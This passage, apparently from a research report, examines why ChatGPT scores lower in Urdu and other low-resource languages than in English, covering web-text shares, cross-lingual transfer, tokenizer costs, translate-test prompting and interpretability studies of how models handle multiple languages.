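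Swahili may not have had much less usable text than Urdu. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained the models in *ATLAS* on MADLAD-400, a collection drawn from Common Crawl. After cleaning, it has 2.7 billion characters of Urdu, about 13% more than the 2.4 billion of Swahili. OpenAI filtered its own copy of the crawl differently, and no one outside the company knows the resulting ratio of Urdu to Swahili.

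**Script.** Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, like English, while Urdu uses a version of the Arabic script. Hindi is Urdu's closest major relative and has nearly six times its share of Common Crawl, but it is written in Devanagari, so a word that sounds the same in both languages is a different string of symbols to the model. This may have made it harder for ChatGPT to use what it had learned from Hindi when reading Urdu. Script can't fully explain the gap, because ChatGPT also did very badly in Quechua and Guarani, which use Latin letters.

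Swahili and Urdu have both borrowed many words from English and Arabic, and Urdu has also borrowed from Persian, so word order may matter more than vocabulary. Swahili and English usually put the verb before its object, while Urdu puts it at the end. But Turkish also puts the verb at the end, and ChatGPT scored 57.1% in it. No one has tested which of these differences mattered for ChatGPT.

The two languages nearly tied in text-davinci-003, but Swahili led in gpt-3.5-turbo. If the two models learned from similar text, something other than training text gave Swahili its lead. The prompts may have contributed, since Ahuja and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to answer "Yes, No, or Maybe" and gpt-3.5-turbo to answer "True, False, or Neither".

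### What models learn from other languages

Bulgarian and Thai are a clearer exception than Swahili and Urdu. Bulgarian has less text in Common Crawl than Thai (0.29% compared with 0.41%), but ChatGPT scored 59.7% in Bulgarian and 44.7% in Thai. Judging by XLM-R's gains, better test translations would probably have narrowed that difference by only about a point. Bulgarian is related to Russian and uses nearly the same alphabet, so it could have benefited from Russian text, which is about 20 times as plentiful as Bulgarian text. Thai has its own script and no close relative with a lot of text online. It is also written without spaces between words, which may cause difficulties.

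To measure transfer directly, researchers have to train models on different mixtures of languages and compare them. Chang and colleagues did this with more than 10,000 small models in 252 languages. They first trained models on a single language, using between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, to see how much each increase in text improved the models' predictions. Then they added text from ten other languages and calculated how much extra text in the original language would have had the same effect.

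For languages with only 1 million tokens of text, adding 100 million tokens from similar languages helped about as much as adding 33% more text, or 330,000 tokens, in the language itself. Adding 100 million tokens from dissimilar languages was equivalent to 22% more text. Adding only 10 million tokens from other languages made almost no difference.

Similar grammar seemed to matter more than shared vocabulary. The grammatical similarity of the added languages accounted for 24.2% of the variation in results, and including geographic closeness and shared vocabulary raised that to only 26.4%. Grammatical similarity may partly reflect family relationships, because related languages tend to have similar grammar.

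An extra 33% is tiny compared with English's advantage over Urdu, which is nearly 1,700-fold in Common Crawl. But the benefit grew with model size, from 12% in the smallest models to 33% in the largest, and GPT-3 was almost 4,000 times larger than the largest of these. The experiment also measured only how well models predicted the next token, and *Goldfish* suggests that reasoning may transfer better. Its small one-language models predicted text better than the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM in 43% of BLOOM's languages, but they did worse than larger multilingual models on reasoning tests. The difference in size could also explain their lower reasoning scores.

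Longpre and colleagues used larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and ran 774 training experiments. They fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss that no model can avoid, N is the number of parameters, and D is the effective amount of text. The remaining letters are constants estimated from the experiments. In models trained only on Hindi, β was 0.39, so ten times as much text would cut the last term by about 59%. A second tenfold increase would cut what remains of that term by the same percentage, so it would help far less than the first.

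The effective amount of text includes other languages, at a discount:

D = own text + τ₁ × text in language 1 + τ₂ × text in language 2 + … + τ × all other text

Each τ is the value of another language's text relative to text in the target language. Text counts for less each time the model sees it again, which matters for languages with little text.

Longpre and colleagues tested the formula on training runs that they had not used to fit it. It explained 70% of the variation in loss when it included only a language's own text, and 98% when it also included the other languages. Results for new mixtures of languages were harder to predict. The formula explained 64% of that variation with a language's own text alone, 66% with all other languages lumped together, and 82% when up to three of them had their own weights. So it mattered which other languages a model had learned, as well as how much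 text it had seen in them.

They also measured how much one language helped another. They trained a model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens, then counted how many tokens a model trained half on that language and half on another needed to predict the target language equally well:

transfer score = (2 × 42 billion − tokens needed) / 42 billion

If the two-language model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are in the target language, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the other language has helped, and the score is 0.5. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that shared a script and −0.39 for pairs that didn't. Most combinations therefore slowed learning, but pairs with a shared script slowed it less on average. English was among the five most helpful languages to add for 19 of 30 target languages.

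The scores for Urdu were negative with every other language, but they do not establish that Urdu gains nothing from Hindi or English. Longpre and colleagues trained two-language models only for pairs among ten languages, not including Urdu, and estimated Urdu's scores with a statistical model. The method also assumes 42 billion tokens of training in the target language alone, and a model would have to go over the Urdu text in MADLAD-400 dozens of times to reach that number. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to how much other languages help once Urdu text runs out, which is when transfer matters most.

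### Competition for space in the model

Training a model on more languages can also make it worse at each one, because the languages share a limited number of parameters. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

In experiments by Chang and colleagues, adding text in other languages did the most harm to performance in languages that already had plenty of text. When they added 1 billion tokens of other languages to 1 billion tokens of the target language, the effect was like removing 63% of the target language's text. In the smallest models, it was like removing 88%. The harm was smaller in larger models, which suggests that limited model capacity was the cause.

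Longpre and colleagues trained models on 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each, and added the number of languages, K, to their formula:

L = E + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

In this version, D is the text in one language. With ten times as many languages, the middle term, which reflects the limits of the model's size, rises by about 29%. The last term falls by about 9%, because training on one language also improves the model in others, so each language needs slightly less text of its own. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. Training it would take about 3.8 times as much computing, nearly the same as training four separate models of the original size.

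In a model as large as GPT-3, competition between languages for the model's capacity was probably a smaller problem than the shortage of text. GPT-3 had more than 20 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments, and the penalty from competition shrinks as models get larger. But about 93% of GPT-3's training text was English, so its languages did not compete on equal terms. OpenAI has also not published the size of gpt-3.5-turbo.

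Developers also partly control the mix of languages. Longpre and colleagues trained one set of models on over 400 languages, with English making up 5% of the training text and Urdu 0.82%, about 30 times Urdu's share of Common Crawl. Raising a small language's share means repeating its text, with diminishing returns, and training less on English.

### The quality of the text

Counts of web text can overstate how much a model could learn from it, partly because language-detection software mislabels some pages. These errors matter most for small languages. Suppose a program wrongly labels one English page in 10,000 as Swahili. English makes up 45.9% of Common Crawl, so the mislabelled pages would make up about 0.0046% of the archive. If genuine Swahili pages made up 0.0077%, then 37% of the pages labelled Swahili would actually be English. The wrong labels would not affect the training of a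 model such as GPT-3, which learned from unlabelled text, but the model would have seen less Swahili than the count indicated.

Cleaning removes some of the bad text, but it works better in some languages than in others. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a project that assembled text in 2,282 languages, criticizes the common practice of discarding pages that fall outside fixed limits, such as a minimum number of words. Average word counts vary between languages, so a limit that works in one may discard good pages or keep bad ones in another. Cleaning cut the Bengali text in MADLAD-400 from 16.8 billion characters to 4.3 billion, a loss of 74%, while Telugu lost 31%. These figures don't show how much of the discarded Bengali was worthless.

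Machine-translated pages are harder to remove, because they are in the right language and may look normal. A model trained on them will pick up the translation software's mistakes and stiff phrasing. Singh and colleagues suspected that some 2024 models had learned much of their Yoruba from such pages. No one has measured how much machine-translated text was in GPT-3.5's training data, so its effect on the gap is unknown.

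### Tuning on human feedback

OpenAI's tuning could have widened the gap even if pretraining had treated every language equally. If nearly all of the trainers' example conversations and rankings were in English, ChatGPT would have had less training in following instructions in Urdu, and the reward model would have had little data for scoring Urdu replies. OpenAI has not published the mix of languages in ChatGPT's tuning data, but it reported that about 96% of the data used to tune InstructGPT, an earlier model with similar training, was in English.

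The differences between two GPT-3.5-era models show that the amount of web text was not the only influence on the gap. Ahuja and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo the same kind of prompt on XStoryCloze, the test of story endings.

| Language | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.3 | 96.8 | −1.5 |
| Swahili | 78.1 | 92.3 | +14.2 |
| Hindi | 77.8 | 91.1 | +13.3 |
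| Telugu | 57.6 | 73.1 | +15.5 |

Swahili's gap with English shrank from 20.2 points to 4.5 in a few months, although the text available on the web had hardly changed. Different tuning may explain this, but OpenAI could also have trained gpt-3.5-turbo on more text or changed the model in other ways. On XNLI, Hindi improved by 7.9 points and Urdu fell by 0.9, so whatever changed did not help every language.

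### What only OpenAI could settle

Researchers can't work out how much each cause contributed to the gap without knowing how much text in each language remained after OpenAI's filtering, how often the model saw it, and which languages the human trainers used. Even then, the causes would be hard to separate, because a language with little web text probably also had little tuning data. The best test would be to retrain the same model with more Urdu and change nothing else. Experiments like those of Longpre and colleagues come close to this, but they use much smaller models and a different mix of languages.

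The imbalance between languages on the web has continued. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, about the same as its 45.9% share of Common Crawl in the figures Lai and colleagues used in 2023. Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries remain underrepresented, including some with hundreds of millions of speakers. A count of addresses gives a one-line page the same weight as a long article, so it is only a rough guide to how much text a model could learn from.

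## What difference does the splitting of text into tokens make?

ChatGPT's tokenizer split Urdu text into about 4.4 times as many tokens as the same text in English. Urdu therefore cost more to process through OpenAI's API, took longer to generate and left less room in the prompt. Splitting words into smaller pieces may also have lowered accuracy, but experiments from 2026 suggest that changing the tokenizer usually moves scores by only a few percentage points. In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new vocabulary, which cut the ratio to about 1.7.

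### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual way of encoding text, an English letter takes one byte and a letter of the Arabic script, which Urdu uses, takes two. OpenAI's tokenizers group these bytes into tokens with a method called byte-pair encoding:

1. Start with a vocabulary of 256 tokens, one for each possible byte.
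2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large sample of text.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token, and replace that pair throughout the sample.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size, which was about 100,000 tokens for ChatGPT.

The tokenizer splits a new text by applying the same merges in the order it learned them. Where no merge applies, it leaves smaller pieces, down to single bytes. It can therefore represent any script, but text in a script that was rare in the sample breaks into small pieces.

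In English, "t" often comes before "h", so an early merge creates "th", and a second can add the "e" of "the". The Urdu word میں, which can mean "I" or "in", has three letters and six bytes, so it takes five merges to become one token. Each merge happens only when its pair is the most common in the sample, which also includes English and computer code. *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that the sample for ChatGPT's tokenizer contained hardly any Arabic or Persian. With so little text in the Arabic script, few whole Urdu words could enter the vocabulary.

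### One greeting in English and Urdu

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) shows a short greeting in 20 languages, with the number of tokens before and after the vocabulary changed. The greeting begins "Hello, my name is GPT-4o" in English and "ہیلو، میرا نام جی پی ٹی-4o ہے" in Urdu. The table covers the whole greeting, and the byte counts include spaces and punctuation.

| | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
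| Letters | 58 | 60 |
| Bytes | 82 | 148 |
| Tokens with the older vocabulary | 27 | 82 |
| Tokens with GPT-4o's vocabulary | 24 | 33 |

The English and Urdu versions have almost the same number of letters, but the Urdu one has 1.8 times as many bytes. With the older vocabulary, an average token covered three bytes of English but only 1.8 bytes of Urdu, so Urdu needed about 1.7 times as many tokens for the same number of bytes. Together, these differences gave Urdu three times as many tokens, which held about one character each on average, compared with about three in English.

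### Ratios for larger samples

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared token counts for the same 2,000 sentences from FLORES-200 in about 200 languages. With ChatGPT's tokenizer, Urdu needed 4.39 times as many tokens as English. The ratio was 4.79 for Hindi, 3.28 for Persian, 1.95 for Swahili and 1.60 for French. The highest was 15.05, for Shan, a language of Myanmar. With the older vocabulary used by text-davinci-003, Urdu's ratio was 6.30.

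Training a tokenizer on equal amounts of each language would reduce these differences but not remove them. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, trained tokenizers on translations of the same text, with one language for each script. Text in some scripts still needed more tokens than text in others, even with a vocabulary of 50,000.

### Price, speed and room in the prompt

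OpenAI charged developers for each token the model read or wrote, so a text with 4.4 times as many tokens cost 4.4 times as much. Ahia and colleagues estimated that most Indian languages with non-Latin scripts and a moderate amount of text online cost nearly five times as much as English. In their summarization tests, they paid up to four times as much for Telugu and Amharic. They found that the more expensive languages tended to be spoken in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

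Developers and their customers paid the extra cost, since the ChatGPT website was free. But gpt-3.5-turbo was a tenth the price of text-davinci-003, so processing an Urdu text with it was cheaper than processing the English version with the older model.

Replies in Urdu were slower because ChatGPT writes one token at a time and Urdu needs more tokens. If each token takes equally long, a reply with four times as many tokens takes four times as long. Reading is less affected, because a model can process many input tokens at once. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older model that reads text but does not write it, and found that Shan took almost twice as long as English, although it had nearly 19 times as many tokens.

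The first gpt-3.5-turbo could handle 4,096 tokens at once, including its reply. Token counts in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) imply that this was enough for about 155 average FLORES-200 sentences in English but only 36 in Urdu. A later version could handle about 16,000 tokens, enough for nearly as much Urdu as the first version could hold in English.

Text that splits into more tokens leaves less room in the prompt, which could lower scores directly. In the summarization tests by Ahia and colleagues, most Telugu and Amharic articles left no space for even one solved example. Examples usually improved ChatGPT's results in the languages where they fitted, so leaving them out probably lowered its scores in Telugu and Amharic. When Ahuja and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on questions about passages in Indian languages, the full prompts did not fit. They had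 to select parts of each passage automatically, and they attributed some of the model's low scores to poor selection.

Lack of room in the prompt can't explain Urdu's low scores on XNLI, which tests whether a model can judge how two sentences relate. The sentence pairs are short, and Urdu trailed English by more than 26 points whether the prompt contained eight examples or none.

### Did finer splitting make the models less accurate?

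A model might have more trouble learning a word's meaning if the word is split into letters or bytes. Ahuja and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing gpt-3.5-turbo's scores with the average number of tokens per word in each language. English words are usually one or two tokens, while Tamil and Malayalam words averaged about ten. On six tasks, scores fell as the number of tokens per word rose, with correlations stronger than −0.7.

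These correlations can't show that splitting caused the low scores, because languages whose text is split into more tokens also tend to have less training text. But token counts may help explain why XNLI scores were higher for Swahili than for Urdu, and for Bulgarian than for Thai, even though Swahili and Bulgarian have less text in Common Crawl. Swahili needed 1.95 times as many tokens as English and Bulgarian 2.64 times, while Urdu and Thai each needed 4.39 times as many.

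Translation scores fit the theory less well. The table compares the token ratios from Petrov and colleagues with ChatGPT's translation scores from Robinson and colleagues, expressed as a share of NLLB's scores.

| Language | Tokens relative to English | ChatGPT's score as a share of NLLB's |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.95 | 103% |
| Hausa | 2.00 | 41% |
| Zulu | 2.20 | 47% |
| Igbo | 2.44 | 36% |
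| Urdu | 4.39 | 85% |
| Hindi | 4.79 | 85% |
| Bengali | 5.84 | 77% |
| Telugu | 8.34 | 62% |
| Lao | 9.62 | 40% |

Among the Asian languages in the table, ChatGPT did worse as the token ratio rose. But it did much worse in Hausa, Zulu and Igbo than in Urdu, even though Urdu needed about twice as many tokens. Hausa, Zulu and Igbo are written in Latin letters, so the tokenizer can build their words from pieces it learned from English and other European languages. This lowers the token count but doesn't help the model understand the words.

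The vocabulary changed between text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, but the gains in XNLI scores don't follow the reductions in tokens. Hindi's ratio fell from 7.46 to 4.79, and its score rose by 7.9 points. Urdu's ratio fell from 6.30 to 4.39, but its score fell by 0.9 points. Swahili's ratio hardly changed, from 2.13 to 1.95, and its score rose by 6.1 points. OpenAI probably changed other things between the two models as well.

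### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

Researchers can separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training text by training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, analysed 159 models, 59 of them from two earlier projects of this kind. One group consisted of 14 models trained on English, Turkish, Chinese, Italian and Persian. Their tokenizers' vocabularies ranged from 259 tokens, almost all of them single bytes, to about 250,000. Within each language, the best model's average score was between 3.4 and 8.0 percentage points higher than the worst model's.

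Some of that difference may have come from model size, since a larger vocabulary adds parameters. The difference is also far smaller than ChatGPT's 26.5-point gap between English and Urdu on XNLI. This comparison is rough because the 14 models were small and were evaluated on different tests, and weak models may score badly with any tokenizer.

Lopardo and colleagues trained the other 100 models themselves, each on one of five languages, including Urdu, with vocabularies of different sizes. Across all the groups of models, they tested 27 existing measures of tokenizer quality, and none, including tokens per word, reliably predicted scores across languages and tasks.

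*The Token Tax* (2026) tested 10 models in 16 African languages and found that more tokens per word consistently went with lower accuracy. This seems to contradict Lopardo and colleagues' result, but *The Token Tax* compares languages, which also differ in how much text the models learned from. Lopardo and colleagues compare tokenizers within the same language, which removes that difference. Their result suggests that much of the correlation across languages comes from something other than the number of tokens.

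The choice of tokenizer still matters most for languages with little training text. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers and measured how well they predicted text in 31 languages. The less training text a language had, the more its results varied between tokenizers. For every language they studied, leaving it out of the sample of text used to build the tokenizer made models worse at predicting it. Urdu probably had a similar disadvantage with ChatGPT's tokenizer, whose sample seems to have contained little text in Urdu's script.

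Giving every language an equal share of the sample, or giving the largest shares to the languages with the least training text, made models worse at predicting the smaller languages. A larger share gives a language more tokens of its own, but many of them may be too rare in the training text for the model to learn well.

Other experiments found clearer benefits. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) trained 39 models, each on one or two of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A tokenizer designed to treat languages more fairly generally raised accuracy, by an average of 5.2 points in German and 2.3 points in English. It also fit 20% to 48% more text into the same number of tokens, so the models saw more text during training. The extra text did not fully explain why the models became better at predicting text, so the way the tokenizer divided words probably mattered too.

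### GPT-4o's vocabulary and current models

GPT-4o's tokenizer has about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as ChatGPT's first one. Making room for other languages need not lengthen English text much, because the last tokens added to a large vocabulary are rarely used. Petrov and colleagues found that English text would take only about 10% more tokens with a third of ChatGPT's vocabulary.

In November 2026, Arimbur and colleagues published a table of token ratios for the Indian languages in FLORES-200. It includes tokenizers from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Sarvam AI, an Indian one.

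| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 2.37 | 1.53 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 3.77 | 1.46 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

GPT-4o's vocabulary removed most of Urdu's disadvantage, but Odia still needed five times as many tokens as English, and Santali's ratio got slightly worse. DeepSeek's newer V4 models split ordinary text the same way as V3. Anthropic and Google don't publish the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini, so these figures don't cover those models.

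A tokenizer built for Indian languages may not suit Urdu. Sarvam-1, an earlier model from the same company, has a ratio of 1.14 for Hindi but 7.41 for Urdu, and the Urdu ratio is worse than ChatGPT's in 2023. Sarvam-1's ratios for Sindhi and Kashmiri in Arabic script are also high, so its vocabulary probably includes few sequences of Arabic letters.

Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations. With GPT-5 mini, it would cost about 9,400 rupees in English and 15,700 in Urdu. With GPT-4o, the English version would cost 56,600 rupees, so the model can affect the cost more than the language does. These estimates assume all the text is in the customer's language. Fixed instructions in English would narrow the difference between the two languages.

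The new vocabulary also removed a reason to type Urdu in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues compared about 9,800 pieces of Urdu Wikipedia text in Urdu script and in Latin letters. The Latin version needed 52% fewer tokens than the Urdu script with ChatGPT's older tokenizer, but it needs 10% more with GPT-4o's.

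## Did working through English close the gap?

Working through English closed part of the gap, more on some tasks than on others. When Ahuja and colleagues machine-translated the Urdu questions in XNLI into English, gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 54%, still far below its 76.2% on the original English questions. On a test of story endings, translation brought the average score to within about three points of the English score. Prompts that told the model to restate each question in English raised its scores in other languages, but they also raised its English scores, so the gap often shrank only slightly.

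### Three kinds of prompt

Ahuja and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the models, all with English instructions. For an Urdu item from XNLI, they worked like this:

- **Examples in the same language.** The prompt contained eight solved Urdu items, followed by the new Urdu item.
- **Examples in English.** The prompt contained eight solved English items, followed by the new Urdu item.
- **Translate-test.** The prompt contained eight solved English items, followed by an English translation of the new item by Microsoft's Bing Translator.

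Text-davinci-003 often did as well with English examples as with examples in the language of the question, but gpt-3.5-turbo did worse with English ones, especially on XCOPA, the cause-and-effect test. There it often replied that it did not understand Quechua or Haitian Creole. A few examples in Quechua can show a model that it should answer anyway, even though they can't teach it much of the language.

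The table compares average scores for same-language examples and translate-test.

| Test | text-davinci-003, original language | text-davinci-003, translated | gpt-3.5-turbo, original language | gpt-3.5-turbo, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 59.3 | 67.0 | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS-X) | 67.1 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 75.2 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 81.9 |
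| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.7 | 94.8 | 87.7 | 93.8 |

gpt-3.5-turbo led on all four tests in the original languages, but text-davinci-003 was slightly ahead on all four after translation. The newer model's advantage therefore seems to have come from reading other languages better, not from reasoning better.

Translation helped most in low-resource languages. Averaged over several tasks, gpt-3.5-turbo's relative gains in Burmese, Tamil and Telugu could exceed 30%, enough to raise a score from 60% to 78%. In high-resource languages, the two methods gave similar results. Even GPT-4 benefited in Burmese, where its score on story endings rose from 77.6% to 93.2%.

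### What the partial recovery implies

Translating the Urdu into English raised gpt-3.5-turbo's XNLI score by 4.9 points, which suggests that working directly in Urdu had lowered the score by at least that much. A machine translation can't add meaning that the original sentence lacks, and it may lose some, so translation should not have helped if the model handled Urdu as well as English.

After translation, the model still scored 22.2 points below its English score. It received the translated items in English, so its reading of Urdu can't explain the gap. The likely causes are Bing's translation errors, nuances lost in translation, and faults in the Urdu questions themselves. Native speakers' labels matched the official ones for only 60% of the Urdu pairs that Agrawal and colleagues checked.

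But poor reading of Urdu may have lowered the model's score in the original test by much more than 4.9 points. Bing's mistakes reduced the score after translation, so a better translator might have produced a larger gain. The gap of about 19 points that remains after allowing for errors in the Urdu questions is a rough upper limit, so poor reading probably lowered the score by between 5 and 19 points.

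Even the lower figure is uncertain. Translate-test put both the examples and the question into English, and the English examples may have caused some of the gain. The Urdu questions were also translations from English, so translating them back may have produced sentences close to ones the model had seen in training. Questions originally written in Urdu would not have that advantage.

Results also varied between studies. In *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate and found no average benefit for gpt-3.5-turbo on XNLI. Its average score fell from 52.6% to 52.2% without examples and from 61.4% to 58.3% with five.

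The story-ending task provides clearer evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo's main problem, at least on that task, was reading the original language. It averaged 93.8% after translation, compared with 96.8% in English. A rough translation usually preserves enough of the plot to identify the right ending, but it can easily lose the small differences in meaning that decide an XNLI answer. Losing those differences may also explain why translation lowered its score on paraphrases, where it had to judge whether two similar sentences mean the same thing.

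### When the model does the translating

Translate-test relies on a separate translator trained on large collections of translated text. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could do without one. Each model translated a question into English, using four translated sentences as examples, and then answered the translated question.

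The study tested two families of openly available models, XGLM, which covers many languages, and LLaMA, which was trained mostly on English. The largest LLaMA, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 43.1% across five tests when it answered directly and 46.6% when it translated into English first. On XNLI, its score rose from 37.0% to 43.5%. Translations from NLLB, a dedicated translation system, gave even better results, but this advantage shrank as the models got larger.

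The models gained no new knowledge between the two attempts, so they must have had some ability they did not use when answering directly. The size of the effect is less certain, because Etxaniz and colleagues used Google Translate to make prompts where none existed in the language of the question, and awkward prompts may have lowered the direct scores.

In the largest models, self-translation helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones, the reverse of what Ahuja and colleagues found with Bing. A likely reason is that an outside translator adds knowledge of the language that the model lacks. A model that processes Urdu poorly will also translate it poorly, and will then work from a flawed translation.

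### Telling the model to restate the question in English

Huang and colleagues combined translation and problem-solving in one prompt, a method they called cross-lingual-thought prompting. They told the model to act as an expert in the task and language, restate the question in English, solve it step by step, and give the answer in a fixed format. The original question stayed in the prompt, so the model could still refer to it.

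The table gives results for gpt-3.5-turbo without solved examples.

| Test | Language | Basic prompt | Cross-lingual-thought prompt | Gap with English, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | English | 65.4 | 74.4 | |
| XNLI | Urdu | 44.8 | 57.3 | 20.6 → 17.1 |
| XNLI | Hindi | 49.2 | 61.3 | 16.2 → 13.1 |
| XNLI | Thai | 44.8 | 62.1 | 20.6 → 12.3 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | English | 32.0 | 84.4 | |
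| School mathematics (MGSM) | Swahili | 24.4 | 70.8 | 7.6 → 13.6 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | Telugu | 7.6 | 42.0 | 24.4 → 42.4 |

Urdu scores on XNLI rose 12.5 points, but English scores also rose 9.0 points, even though English questions don't need translating. So most of Urdu's improvement may have come from other parts of the prompt, such as the clearer answer format.

In mathematics, the gaps in the table grew because English improved so much. The basic prompt contained only the problem, and the model could reply with a number and no working. Its average score across 11 languages rose from 23.3% to 45.5% when Huang and colleagues asked only for step-by-step reasoning, and to 70.0% with the full prompt. Relative to English, the languages became more equal, with Telugu's score rising from about a quarter of the English score to half.

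Huang and colleagues removed the instructions one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the instruction to restate the question in English, the score fell from 61.3% to 56.1% on XNLI in Hindi and from 72.6% to 62.0% on mathematics in Chinese. Restating helped, but Hindi's score without it was still 6.9 points higher than with the basic prompt. They did not report this comparison for Urdu.

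The method also lowered some scores. With five solved examples in the prompt, it raised the mathematics score from 44.0% to 69.8% in Thai but lowered it from 56.6% to 40.8% in Telugu. Without examples, the average paraphrase score fell from 65.5% to 63.6%. Huang and colleagues suspect that restating the sentences sometimes changed their meaning.

### Do models work in English internally?

A model could already process an Urdu question through something close to English without writing any English, even if telling it to use English helps. To check for this, researchers have to examine the numbers inside the model, which they can't do for GPT-3.5 because OpenAI has not released it.

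Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama-2, an open model whose training text was about 90% English. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, h, and changes this list in a series of steps called layers. After the last layer, it multiplies the list by a table of numbers, U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = U × h

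The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to produce it next. A technique called the logit lens applies the same calculation after earlier layers, which shows what the model would produce if it stopped there.

In one test, Llama-2 had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The final layer favoured the correct Chinese character, but several middle layers favoured the English word "flower". The pattern was similar across many words. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. English led in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese led in the last 10.

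This does not prove that the model translated the word into English and then into Chinese, because the logit lens can only show the numbers as tokens, and most of the information in the middle layers had little to do with choosing the next token. Wendler and colleagues think these layers represent concepts, and that the concepts lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English. They tested only simple tasks with single-word answers, mainly in Chinese, French, German and Russian.

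Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different method that breaks a model's activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens provides, because it shows that changing a shared feature changes the answer.

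Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The example also used three languages with plenty of text online, so it doesn't show how well the sharing works for Urdu.

The concepts a model shares across languages need not come from English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models retrained on different mixtures of languages formed shared representations even when no language dominated the mixture. But low-resource languages may be less closely connected to English inside a model. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that internal states for questions in Swahili and Telugu were less similar to those for the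 same questions in English than the states for high-resource languages were. For Swahili, this was true whether or not the model answered correctly. Weaker connections to English could explain why explicit translation helps, but the comparison can't establish the cause.

### Reasoning models and the user's language

Many newer models, called "reasoning models", write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often in a language other than the user's. Bajpai (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, found that two small models based on DeepSeek's R1 frequently switched to English partway through their reasoning, even when the whole prompt was in another language. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a "quote-and-think" pattern, in which a model quotes phrases from the original question and discusses them in English.

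Reasoning in English doesn't help if the model misreads the question. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) traces most of the gap between languages to such misunderstandings. Translating only the questions that a model seemed to have misunderstood narrowed the gap, which fits the evidence from translate-test. But *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that although models generally reasoned better in English, they made some translation mistakes they would probably have avoided by working in the language of the question.

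Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested models that had to reason in a particular language. Just telling a model which language to use often failed. A 32-billion-parameter version of R1, told to reason in French about French-language questions from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, used English 97% of the time. When told to reason in Japanese, it mostly used Chinese.

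They then began the model's reasoning with a sentence in the chosen language saying that it would think in that language. Across 11 languages, the share of AIME answers with reasoning in the chosen language rose from 46% to 98%, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. On MGSM, which has easier problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%. Skywork-OR1, another model of the same size, lost 15.2 points of accuracy on AIME and 3.5 on MGSM.

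Those losses partly reflect a lack of training, since the models had learned to reason mainly in English and Chinese. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, gave models much more training in other languages. They rewarded correct answers and added a bonus for reasoning in English for some models and in the language of the question for others. In the languages used for training, the models that reasoned in English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the original model.

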